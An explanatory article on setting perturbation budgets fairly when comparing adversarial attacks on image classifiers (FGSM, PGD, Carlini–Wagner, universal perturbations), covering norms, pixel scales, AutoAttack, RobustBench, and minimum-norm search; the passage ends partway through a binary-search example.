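# Setting perturbation budgets fairly when comparing adversarial attacks (FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and universal perturbations)

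## How the four attacks work and what limits the size of each

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, usually an image, so that a classifier labels it wrongly. Researchers call this change a perturbation, δ, so an attack on the image x produces x + δ. How often an attack works depends heavily on how large δ may be, so an attack usually comes with a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation it may make under a stated measure of size. Four common attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and universal perturbations. They do not all limit size in the same way, and C&W sets no limit, which makes their results hard to compare.

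An ordinary published set-up shows the difficulty. Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, tested a detector that flags adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they made the adversarial images with three attacks. FGSM had a maximum ε of 0.08 and PGD an ε of 0.03, both limits on how far any single pixel value could move. C&W had no ε. It looked for perturbations of small Euclidean length, with a cap of 100 on its iterations. (That is how the paper's appendix lists it; the main text describes C&W as using the same measure of size as the other two.)

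Li and colleagues report how well detectors caught each attack, but not the attacks' own success rates. If they had reported those rates and FGSM's was higher than PGD's, the reason might simply be that FGSM's budget was 2.7 times as large. A higher rate for PGD would be more informative, because every perturbation within its budget of 0.03 is also within FGSM's budget of 0.08, so PGD would have found more errors while searching a smaller space. A reader would learn very little from a 100% success rate for C&W, since it could make δ as large as it needed.

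The detection figures have the same problem. On CIFAR-10, the new detector scored 0.995 against FGSM and 0.971 against PGD, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. FGSM may be easier to detect because of how it works, or because its changes were bigger. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both attacks had an ε of 0.3 and the detector still scored higher against FGSM, 0.999 to 0.989. This hints that budget doesn't fully explain the gap on CIFAR-10, but the evidence is weak because digits are so different from photographs.

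### The classifier, the norms and the pixel scale

An image classifier maps a list of pixel values to one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is its prediction. A loss function L converts these scores to a single number that is low when they favour the correct label y and high when they don't. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights θ to reduce the loss. An attacker with full access to the model can instead hold the weights fixed and change the image to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM, PGD and C&W all use gradients of this kind.

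Four norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, and ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change. For a toy image with three pixel values and δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04), the ℓ0 size is 2, the ℓ1 size is 0.07, the ℓ2 size is 0.05, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.04. No fixed factor converts a size in one norm to a size in another.

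Even within one norm, researchers measure size differently. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a colour pixel once under ℓ0, however many of its three colour values change. An earlier ℓ0 attack counted each colour value separately, so changing all three values of one pixel has size 1 under the first method and size 3 under the second. For ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner use plain Euclidean length, while Li and colleagues describe their measure as a root-mean-square distance normalised by the number of pixels.

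Perturbation budgets are easy to misread because they are reported on two pixel scales. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code divides by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale is the same as a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both scales, giving ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. On a common scale, the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large.

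Some models rescale their inputs again. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, uses an ε of 0.007 on one network and explains that this matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after that network's conversion. On the plain 0–1 scale, the smallest step is about 0.004. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment uses ε = 0.1 on preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so readers need to know the preprocessing to compare that value with another paper's 0.1.

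*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the reference budgets for AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks used by a leading public ranking of robust models. The budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255 in the same norms. Li and colleagues ran PGD just under the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget and FGSM at about two and a half times that budget.

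### FGSM: one step of size ε

FGSM computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Implementations then clip any pixel value outside the valid range. The attack takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

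The reasoning behind the formula comes from linear models. If a model's output is the weighted sum w·x, adding δ changes the output by w·δ. When no entry of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the output increases most if each entry is +ε or −ε, matching the sign of its weight. If the image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the output increases by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows with n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and an ε of 0.03, the output would increase by about 9.

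Logistic regression is linear in this sense, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation the budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% after FGSM at ε = 0.25. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only near x, so the gradient at x may no longer describe how the loss changes after a single long step. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find much the same examples as PGD.

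FGSM is designed to change each input value by exactly ε, the full budget, wherever the gradient is non-zero and clipping doesn't interfere, even if a smaller change would have fooled the classifier. The experimenter therefore sets the perturbation's size by choosing ε, and that size doesn't measure how robust the classifier is.

### PGD: many small steps inside the same limit

PGD repeats the FGSM move with a smaller step α, and after each step brings the result back within the budget:

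$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection onto the ε-ball, the set of all images within distance ε of the original. Projection replaces any point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original value. Under ℓ2, it means shrinking δ to length ε whenever it is longer. The ℓ2 version of the attack also usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign.

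PGD starts at a random point in the ε-ball, computes the gradient there, takes a step of size α, projects back into the ball if the step left it, and repeats from the new point. For their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Those steps would cover a distance of 40 if they all went the same way, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball and then move along it, with projection keeping it inside. The random start matters because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height. This is their main evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attack can do, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a rare, much higher peak that no run found.

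Their CIFAR-10 results are a controlled comparison of FGSM with PGD, because the model, the norm and ε are the same throughout. The model had been adversarially trained, meaning it had learned from attacked images. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The ten-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD comes from PGD's better search, since both attacks had the same ε.

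### C&W: a search for a small perturbation

Carlini and Wagner start from a different question. They choose a wrong class t and ask for the smallest δ that makes the classifier answer t while x + δ remains a valid image. The requirement "the classifier answers t" is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient, so they replace it with a function f that falls to zero or below exactly when the condition holds. They then minimise a sum of two terms, which in the ℓ2 version of the attack is

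$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. While another class has a higher logit than t, f is positive, and minimising it moves the image towards class t. Minimising the first term shrinks δ towards zero.

The constant c sets how heavily the attack weights misclassification relative to perturbation size. If c is too small, the size term dominates and the image hardly changes. If c is too large, the attack crosses the class boundary but produces a larger perturbation than necessary. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their tuning experiments, this took 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient descent steps each, although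 most runs were nearly finished after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues limit the attack to 100 iterations, far fewer than either figure, and a run that stops early may return a larger perturbation than necessary.

Carlini and Wagner take two steps to make sure the result is a valid image. They write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise over w, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 without clipping. They then round each value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding has little effect on an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1, but Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are small enough that rounding can partly undo them. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

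The remaining setting, κ, is a confidence margin. At κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by raising t's logit above that of the strongest other class. At κ = 20, it keeps changing the image until t's logit is 20 higher, which takes the image well past the boundary and makes δ bigger. A larger κ can help adversarial examples fool other models too. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two MNIST models trained on different halves of the data, and found that the share of adversarial examples that also fooled the second model rose steadily with κ, coming close to 100% at about κ = 20. But a distance measured at κ = 20 no longer estimates the smallest change that causes an error, so anyone comparing C&W distances has to state κ, just as anyone comparing PGD results has to state ε.

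The name "C&W" is also sometimes used for an attack that, unlike the original, has a budget. For the CW row in their CIFAR-10 table, Mądry and colleagues optimised Carlini and Wagner's loss function with PGD inside the usual ε of 8, and 46.8% of images were still classified correctly.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker computes once and adds unchanged to every input, aiming to cause errors on most of them. The attacker normally caps the norm of δ at some ε.

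### Two optimisation problems

Behind these procedures lie two different problems. The fixed-budget problem asks for the least correct classification that a given size allows:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The minimum-norm problem asks for the least size that produces a given error:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to the classifier's answer on } x+\delta \text{ differing from } y$$

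In both, x + δ must be a valid image. The original C&W attack is also targeted, meaning that the model must output a chosen class t. A targeted attack generally needs a larger perturbation than one that succeeds with any wrong answer, so perturbation sizes and success rates are comparable only between attacks with the same goal.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as two ways of handling the same trade-off. An attacker wants a confident error and a small perturbation, but improving one worsens the other. Fixed-budget attacks make the error as confident as possible within a set perturbation size, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

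| Attack | What the experimenter fixes | What the attack finds for each image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε, usually in ℓ∞ | an error, or none, at ε |
| PGD | ε, in a chosen norm | an error, or none, within ε |
| C&W | the target class and κ | a distance |
| Universal perturbation | ε, and one δ for all images | an error, or none, from that δ |

With perfect solvers and the right loss, the two problems would agree, because an image has an error within ε exactly when its smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε. Real attacks fall short of this, partly because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is a stand-in for misclassification that depends on the probability given to the correct class and ignores how the rest is shared out. Suppose that at one point the classifier gives the correct class 30% and every other class less, and at another it gives the correct class 40% and a single rival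 60%. It is right at the first point, with a loss of about 1.2, and wrong at the second, with a loss of about 0.9. An attack that maximises the loss could therefore return the first point instead of the second.

The larger reason is that neither problem can be solved exactly in practice for an ordinary deep network. When PGD fails at ε, the ball may still contain a misclassified input. Scionis and colleagues point out that the distance C&W returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. Missing a misclassified input or overestimating the minimum distance makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

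### What the numbers measure

The success rate of an attack at ε is the share of images for which it finds an error with a perturbation no larger than ε. If dₓ is the size of the successful perturbation found for image x (infinite if there is none) and D is the set of test images, then

$$\mathrm{success}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of } x \in D \text{ with } d_x \le \varepsilon}{|D|}$$

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack at ε, and plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve. Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. The two definitions agree only if images that the classifier got wrong before the attack count as successes with dₓ = 0, and papers differ on whether to count them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an adversarial example often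 has to start from a correctly classified image, but that some papers drop this requirement.

The choice of which images to count can shift the success rate for the same run by several points. Twenty-step PGD lowers the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model above from 87.3% to 45.8%. The success rate is 54.2% when counting every image, but 47.5% when counting only those the model classified correctly before the attack.

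Results for minimum-norm attacks are usually summarized by the mean or median distance. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The mean can mislead because papers often take it over successful attacks only. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, against the hardest target class for each image, their preferred version of f succeeded every time, with a mean ℓ2 distance of 6.03. A weaker version, built on the classifier's output probabilities instead of its logits, had a mean of only 2.93 but succeeded just 18% of the time. Its mean was most likely lower because it succeeded on the easy images and the average left out the hard ones. A median over all images, with each failure counted as infinitely far, would have revealed the weaker version's failures.

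Images that the model already misclassifies also distort the mean, by adding distances of zero. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 model was 80% accurate, and they warn that an attack free to pick the easiest wrong class therefore needs no change for a fifth of the images. Their mean distance in that setting was 0.17. If a fifth of the distances were zero, the mean over the remaining images would be about 0.21.

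The success rate of an attack with no budget carries almost no information about the classifier. Carlini and Wagner count a success however large the change, and on that basis their attacks reach 100% on all three datasets they tried, as almost any working attack would. Mądry and colleagues remark that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can recover the label from that. A 100% rate does show that the optimiser runs properly. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise reporting distortion instead of success rate for unbounded attacks.

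If C&W returns a distance for every image, though, one can calculate the success rate at any ℓ2 budget afterwards by counting the images whose distances fall within it. A single PGD run at 0.03 shows which images fooled the model at that budget, but not whether 0.01 would have been enough for them or whether 0.04 would have been enough for the remaining images. To put their C&W attack in a table of success rates, Li and colleagues would have needed to record each image's distance and choose a cut-off. That cut-off would still have been in ℓ2, while the other two attacks in the table had limits in ℓ∞.

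## The case for one common limit set in advance

To compare attacks, researchers most often fix one norm and one ε before running anything, apply them to every attack, and count any attack that needs a larger perturbation as a failure. This is convenient, but supporters also argue that nobody can test a claim of robustness without such a limit, that the limit is meant to keep the true label from changing, and that only the best attack within it matters.

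### Why the limit comes first

If a researcher calls a classifier robust without naming a norm and ε, and a critic finds an altered image that fools it, the researcher can always reply that the change was too large to count. No experiment can settle that dispute. If the researcher instead accepts changes of any size, the claim is false from the start, because the critic can swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Carlini and colleagues make this argument in terms of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They write that without one, proposed defences are often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. The norm and ε are part of the description of what the attacker can do.

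The limit also applies to critics. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 1.5, a critic has to refute the claim with ℓ2 perturbations within that limit. Carlini and colleagues would welcome an attack with an ℓ∞ size below 0.1 as useful research, since it may show that the system has little practical value, but they wouldn't call it a break because the paper made no claim about ℓ∞ perturbations.

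A limit also makes clear what counts as an error. If an attack redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8, a classifier that answers 8 is right, but a program that checks against the original label will record a successful attack. A small ε should rule such cases out. Carlini and colleagues describe this as an assumption and give figures for where it must fail. For MNIST digits, the median ℓ2 distance to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that can't be right. On CIFAR-10, noise with an ℓ∞ size of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable.

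Inside the limit, Carlini and colleagues want the worst result for each image across all attacks, not a separate average for each attack. Let A be the set of attacks and a(x) the image that attack a makes from x, always within ε. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\; \min_{a \in A}\; \text{correct}(a(x))$$

where "correct" is 1 if the classifier gets the image right and 0 if it doesn't. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 8. Each leaves an accuracy of 50% on its own, but together they leave 20%. This pooling needs a common ε. If one attack had a budget of 0.08 and the other 0.03, the 20% would describe neither budget.

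The limit restricts the size of the perturbation but not the computation used to find it. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. On this view, FGSM's speed does not count in its favor, and it is the weaker attack if it finds fewer errors than PGD at the same ε.

### The values in use

Researchers usually take ε from the short list of AutoAttack reference values in Scionis and colleagues, here on the 0–1 pixel scale:

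| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

An ℓ1 budget of 12 would let an attacker move 12 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1, or spread the same total change over more values.

Three of these values also appear in the paper that introduced RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from earlier papers rather than deriving them, and those papers had aimed for values at which the true label should stay the same for any ordinary image. The 8/255 value for CIFAR-10 goes back at least to 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Testing new ℓ∞ attacks on the models that they and one other group had released later became common practice,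 which probably helped the number to spread.

The six values don't carry equal weight. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists four RobustBench rankings based on adversarial attacks: CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ and ℓ2, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) in ℓ∞ at 8/255, and ImageNet in ℓ∞. None uses ℓ1, and none covers ImageNet in ℓ2. Some papers also depart slightly from the standard. An early copy of the ranking, on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* page, marks several models whose creators used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

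### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A shared ε is of little use if everyone picks a different attack and some pick weak ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that most papers relied on PGD or something weaker, often with badly chosen settings. They built AutoAttack so that the user has no attack settings to tune. It runs four attacks in turn, and each one tries only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

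1. APGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, runs for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD runs again with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes one after another.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also aims at nine wrong classes. Its result counts only if it is within ε.
4. Square Attack uses the model's outputs but no gradients, and may query the model 5,000 times.

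APGD's first step has size 2ε, which is large enough to cross the ε-ball in one move. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point found so far.

The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes none of the classifier's answers. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

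$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} Z_i - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where Z_y is the logit of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss.

The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, gives a small example with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A robust CIFAR-10 model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. An ordinary PGD attack left 29 of them correct. APGD with cross-entropy left 27, and APGD with the DLR loss then caused one more error. All three attacks had the same limit, so the difference comes from the quality of the search. Fifty images are too few to show how large that difference usually is.

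In their own, much larger test, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. In the early copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, four proposed defences kept less than 2% accuracy at 8/255, hardly better than a network with no defence. Fixed limits make such checks possible because an outsider knows exactly what a claim covers.

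Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from RobustBench: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. They exclude them because such designs often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier more robust. They also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, and they publish the lowest known robust accuracy beside AutoAttack's figure.

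That second figure can change the ranking. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey, MeanSparse, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. The project's own list puts the same model at 73.10% and ranks it second, behind a model at 73.71%. The most likely explanation is that someone found a stronger attack on MeanSparse within the same 8/255 limit.

AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard tool of the reference benchmark. The benchmark's ranking has slowed down, however. Bunzel counted 186 robust models, with no CIFAR-10 entry dated after 2024. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms showed that the code last changed in March of that year and that the last release was in April.

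Researchers also adapt the test, which weakens comparisons between papers even where ε is the same. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5% above those in the official ranking. The difference matters little within the paper, because every model faces the same reduced test, but it could reverse a close comparison with a published score. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes that RobustBench's entries also differ in architecture, training budget and extra data. A common limit makes the attacks comparable, but given these differences it can't show which training method made a model robust.

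### Holding each attack to the limit

FGSM is the simplest case, since its step size is ε. The experimenter sets it to the common value.

Projection keeps PGD inside the ball, but the attack also has to be able to reach all of it. Under ℓ∞, a pixel value that starts at one edge has to travel 2ε to reach the other, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε and preferably more. Mądry and colleagues' twenty steps of 2 cover 40, in a ball 16 wide. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) used seven steps of 0.00784 with an ε of 0.031, which cover 0.055 in a ball 0.062 wide. With a random start, about one pixel value in nine would begin too close to one edge to reach the opposite one. That shortfall is small, but with steps a tenth as long the attack would hardly leave its starting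 point, and a table would still list it as PGD at 0.031.

Long steps also have a drawback, since they can overshoot good points inside the ball. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, and ε/4 most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises, which would mean the attack hadn't finished.

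For a universal perturbation, the experimenter projects δ onto the ball after each update, as PGD does for a single image. One projection covers every image, because every image receives the same δ. Clipping the perturbed images to valid pixel values cannot make the change larger.

The experimenter has to apply the limit to C&W's results after the attack has run. Carlini and colleagues say that an experimenter may count any adversarial example beyond a chosen distance as a failure, provided the paper states the distance. Suppose C&W returns ℓ2 distances of 0.2, 0.45, 0.6 and 1.1 for four CIFAR-10 images. At the standard limit of 0.5, its success rate is 50%. The experimenter also has to run the version of C&W that minimises the same norm that the limit uses. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 might change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows, so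 the ℓ2 version could fail an ℓ∞ test because it minimises a different norm.

Dang and colleagues' settings give a size limit for FGSM but none for C&W or DeepFool, another attack that looks for the smallest change. They report a robust accuracy of 65.41% under FGSM at ε = 0.031, 81% under C&W and 83% under DeepFool. These figures make FGSM look like the strongest of the three, although it takes only one step and the other two can make changes of any size. The 81% probably reflects a very weak run of C&W, because the attack had only ten iterations and the model scored lower on clean images, at 78.65%. Readers also cannot work out how many of C&W's successes were small enough to count at any given ε.

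### What the cut-off costs C&W

A stated cut-off makes C&W's results usable, but the score then reflects only part of what the attack does. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, shrinking a perturbation from 0.6 to 0.49 turns a failure into a success, but shrinking it from 0.4 to 0.1 doesn't change the score. C&W may reach 0.4 early and then use most of its steps getting down to 0.1. In Carlini and Wagner's tuning experiments, its search took up to 200,000 gradient steps in total, compared with 100 for one run of APGD.

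A comparison at an equal number of steps therefore puts C&W at a disadvantage on easy images. An experimenter who needs only the success rate at 0.5 can save steps by stopping the attack as soon as it finds an error within that distance. But stopping early loses the information about smaller budgets, which is the main reason to run C&W.

Another option is to keep C&W's loss but drop its search for a small δ, as Mądry and colleagues did when they optimised that loss with PGD. Croce and Hein ran APGD with three losses on their 43 models. The average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with C&W's loss and 48.5% with DLR. C&W's loss was therefore clearly better than cross-entropy at a fixed limit, but it was less reliable than DLR. Robust accuracy was 21 points higher with C&W's loss than with DLR on one model, and never more than 5 points lower on any other.

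### Limits taken from real attackers

The argument so far ties ε to the true label, but a limit can also come from what a real attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues say that any defence with a security purpose should model a realistic adversary, such as a spammer, a malware author or someone trying to get explicit pictures past a filter. A malware author has to keep the program working but does not need to keep the change small, and benefits only if the classifier labels a malicious program harmless. If the classifier's inputs are yes-or-no features, it may make more sense to limit how many of them the attacker changes, which is an ℓ0 limit.

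This reasoning supports fixing a limit in advance, but it gives little support to 8/255 in particular. Someone who uploads a doctored picture to get past a filter has no obvious reason to keep every pixel value close to an original that nobody else has seen. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp limits are a poor match for real threats, citing Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 paper *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* among other work. They defend the limits because a precise limit allows careful work, and because a classifier that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

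Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is not an adversarial attack, and according to the documentation, such training does help on average across many kinds of image corruption. Still, a high score at 8/255 is evidence of robustness to small ℓ∞ changes, not to altered images in general.

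Another reason the documentation gives for studying ℓp robustness is that robust models have proved useful for purposes other than defence against attackers, such as transfer learning, where researchers reuse a trained model for a new task. That is a good reason to train such models, but it doesn't favour any particular ε.

### The objection that the values are conventions

Scionis and colleagues call the single ε used in current benchmarks arbitrary, and the history of these values supports this. Regulation doesn't provide a better value either. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and mentions adversarial examples but doesn't specify a test, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST gives no concrete procedure either.

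Supporters of a common limit can accept most of this, because the choice of ε is arbitrary only within a range. If ε is too large, the images become unrecognisable, as most CIFAR-10 images do by 0.2, more than six times the standard value of 8/255. If ε is too small, ordinary models withstand the attack and the test can't distinguish them from robust ones. At 8/255, the accuracy of the ordinary model in RobustBench's early ranking falls from 94.78% to 0.00%, while the best robust models now stay above 70%. A limit of 7/255 or 9/255 would probably have worked as well. The benefit comes from everyone using the same value and choosing it before they see any results, since a researcher who picks ε afterwards can pick the value that makes their own attack look best.

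The standard value is also usually the one defenders trained for. RobustBench tests models at the limits used in their training, whereas DeepSec, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for using excessively large perturbations. A ranking at 8/255 may still not hold at another ε. AutoAttack can also be run at other values, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several ℓ∞ limits on 1,024 images.

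Scionis and colleagues' other complaint is harder to answer. If only the best attack within the limit matters, researchers need to know how close AutoAttack comes to it, and AutoAttack doesn't measure this. A high robust accuracy could therefore mean a strong defence or a weak attack. Scionis and colleagues assembled groups of minimum-norm attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defences, measuring computation in forward and backward passes through the model. In ℓ2, their group matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Croce and colleagues have said they would adopt a new standard attack if it consistently outperformed AutoAttack with similar computation, and this would not change the limits.

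## The case for searching for the smallest successful perturbation

A researcher can have every attack search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier err on each image, as C&W already does, instead of fixing ε. This gives a distance for every image under every attack. The researcher can use these distances to plot robust accuracy at all values of ε, so readers who care about different budgets can use the same plot.

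Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model, but they also recommend this plot. They give two common definitions of robustness: the classifier's average loss under the worst perturbations that a budget permits, and the average or median size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A critic can test claims made under either definition. For example, a critic can refute a claimed median distance of 0.03 by finding smaller successful perturbations for more than half of the same images.

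Reporting the whole curve avoids the complaint that the standard values of ε are arbitrary. It is also fairer to C&W, because shrinking a perturbation from 0.4 to 0.1 improves the attack's result even where the usual limit is 0.5. Cinà and colleagues add that the usual summaries can't be compared directly, because papers on fixed-budget attacks report a success rate at one ε, while papers on minimum-norm attacks report a median distance. Neither number shows what happens at larger budgets. An attack whose success rate stays at 60% however large ε becomes probably has a bug, which a single success rate at 8/255 would not reveal. Carlini and colleagues want the horizontal axis to extend until the attack reaches 100% success.

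FGSM and PGD can't find the smallest successful perturbation on their own, because both take ε as an input. The researcher has to run them several times with different values of ε or change how they work.

### Searching with a fixed-budget attack

The simplest search raises ε a little at a time. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes ART, a software library of attacks and defences with a minimal mode for FGSM. The user chooses a step size and a maximum ε. The library tries FGSM at one step, then two, then three, and returns the first perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. If ε passes the maximum without success, the attack has failed. If FGSM first fools the classifier at 5/255 on some image, a step of 1/255 finds this on the fifth attempt, while a step of 2/255 overshoots and returns 6/255.

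This kind of sweep can take little compute for FGSM, because the gradient at the original image doesn't depend on ε. The attacker computes it once and then needs only a forward pass to check each new value. PGD computes a new gradient at every step, so each new ε requires another full run, and a sweep from 1/255 to 20/255 could take 20 runs for one image.

Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest a binary search on ε for each image. A binary search needs a budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds, and Cinà and colleagues find these by doubling and halving. In ℓ∞, their benchmark, AttackBench, starts at 1/255. If the attack fails it doubles ε, and if the attack succeeds it halves ε, until the outcome changes. The remaining runs test the midpoint of the interval and keep whichever half still contains the change. (The starting values in the other norms are 1 for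 ℓ2, 10 for ℓ1 and 100 for ℓ0.)

Each image gets ten runs, which share 2,000 queries, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. That leaves about 200 queries per run, enough for 100 steps of PGD. For an image that the attack can fool at 5/255 and above, the search goes as follows:

| Run | ε (in 1/255) | Outcome | Where the threshold must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | above 1 |
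| 2 | 2 | fails | above 2 |
| 3 | 4 | fails | above 4 |
| 4 | 8 | succeeds | between 4 and 8 |
| 5 | 6 | succeeds | between 4 and 6 |
| 6 | 5 | succeeds | between 4 and 5 |
| 7 | 4.5 | fails | between 4.5 and 5 |
| 8 | 4.75 | fails | between 4.75 and 5 |
| 9 | 4.875 | fails | between 4.875 and 5 |
| 10 | 4.9375 | fails | between 4.9375 and 5 |

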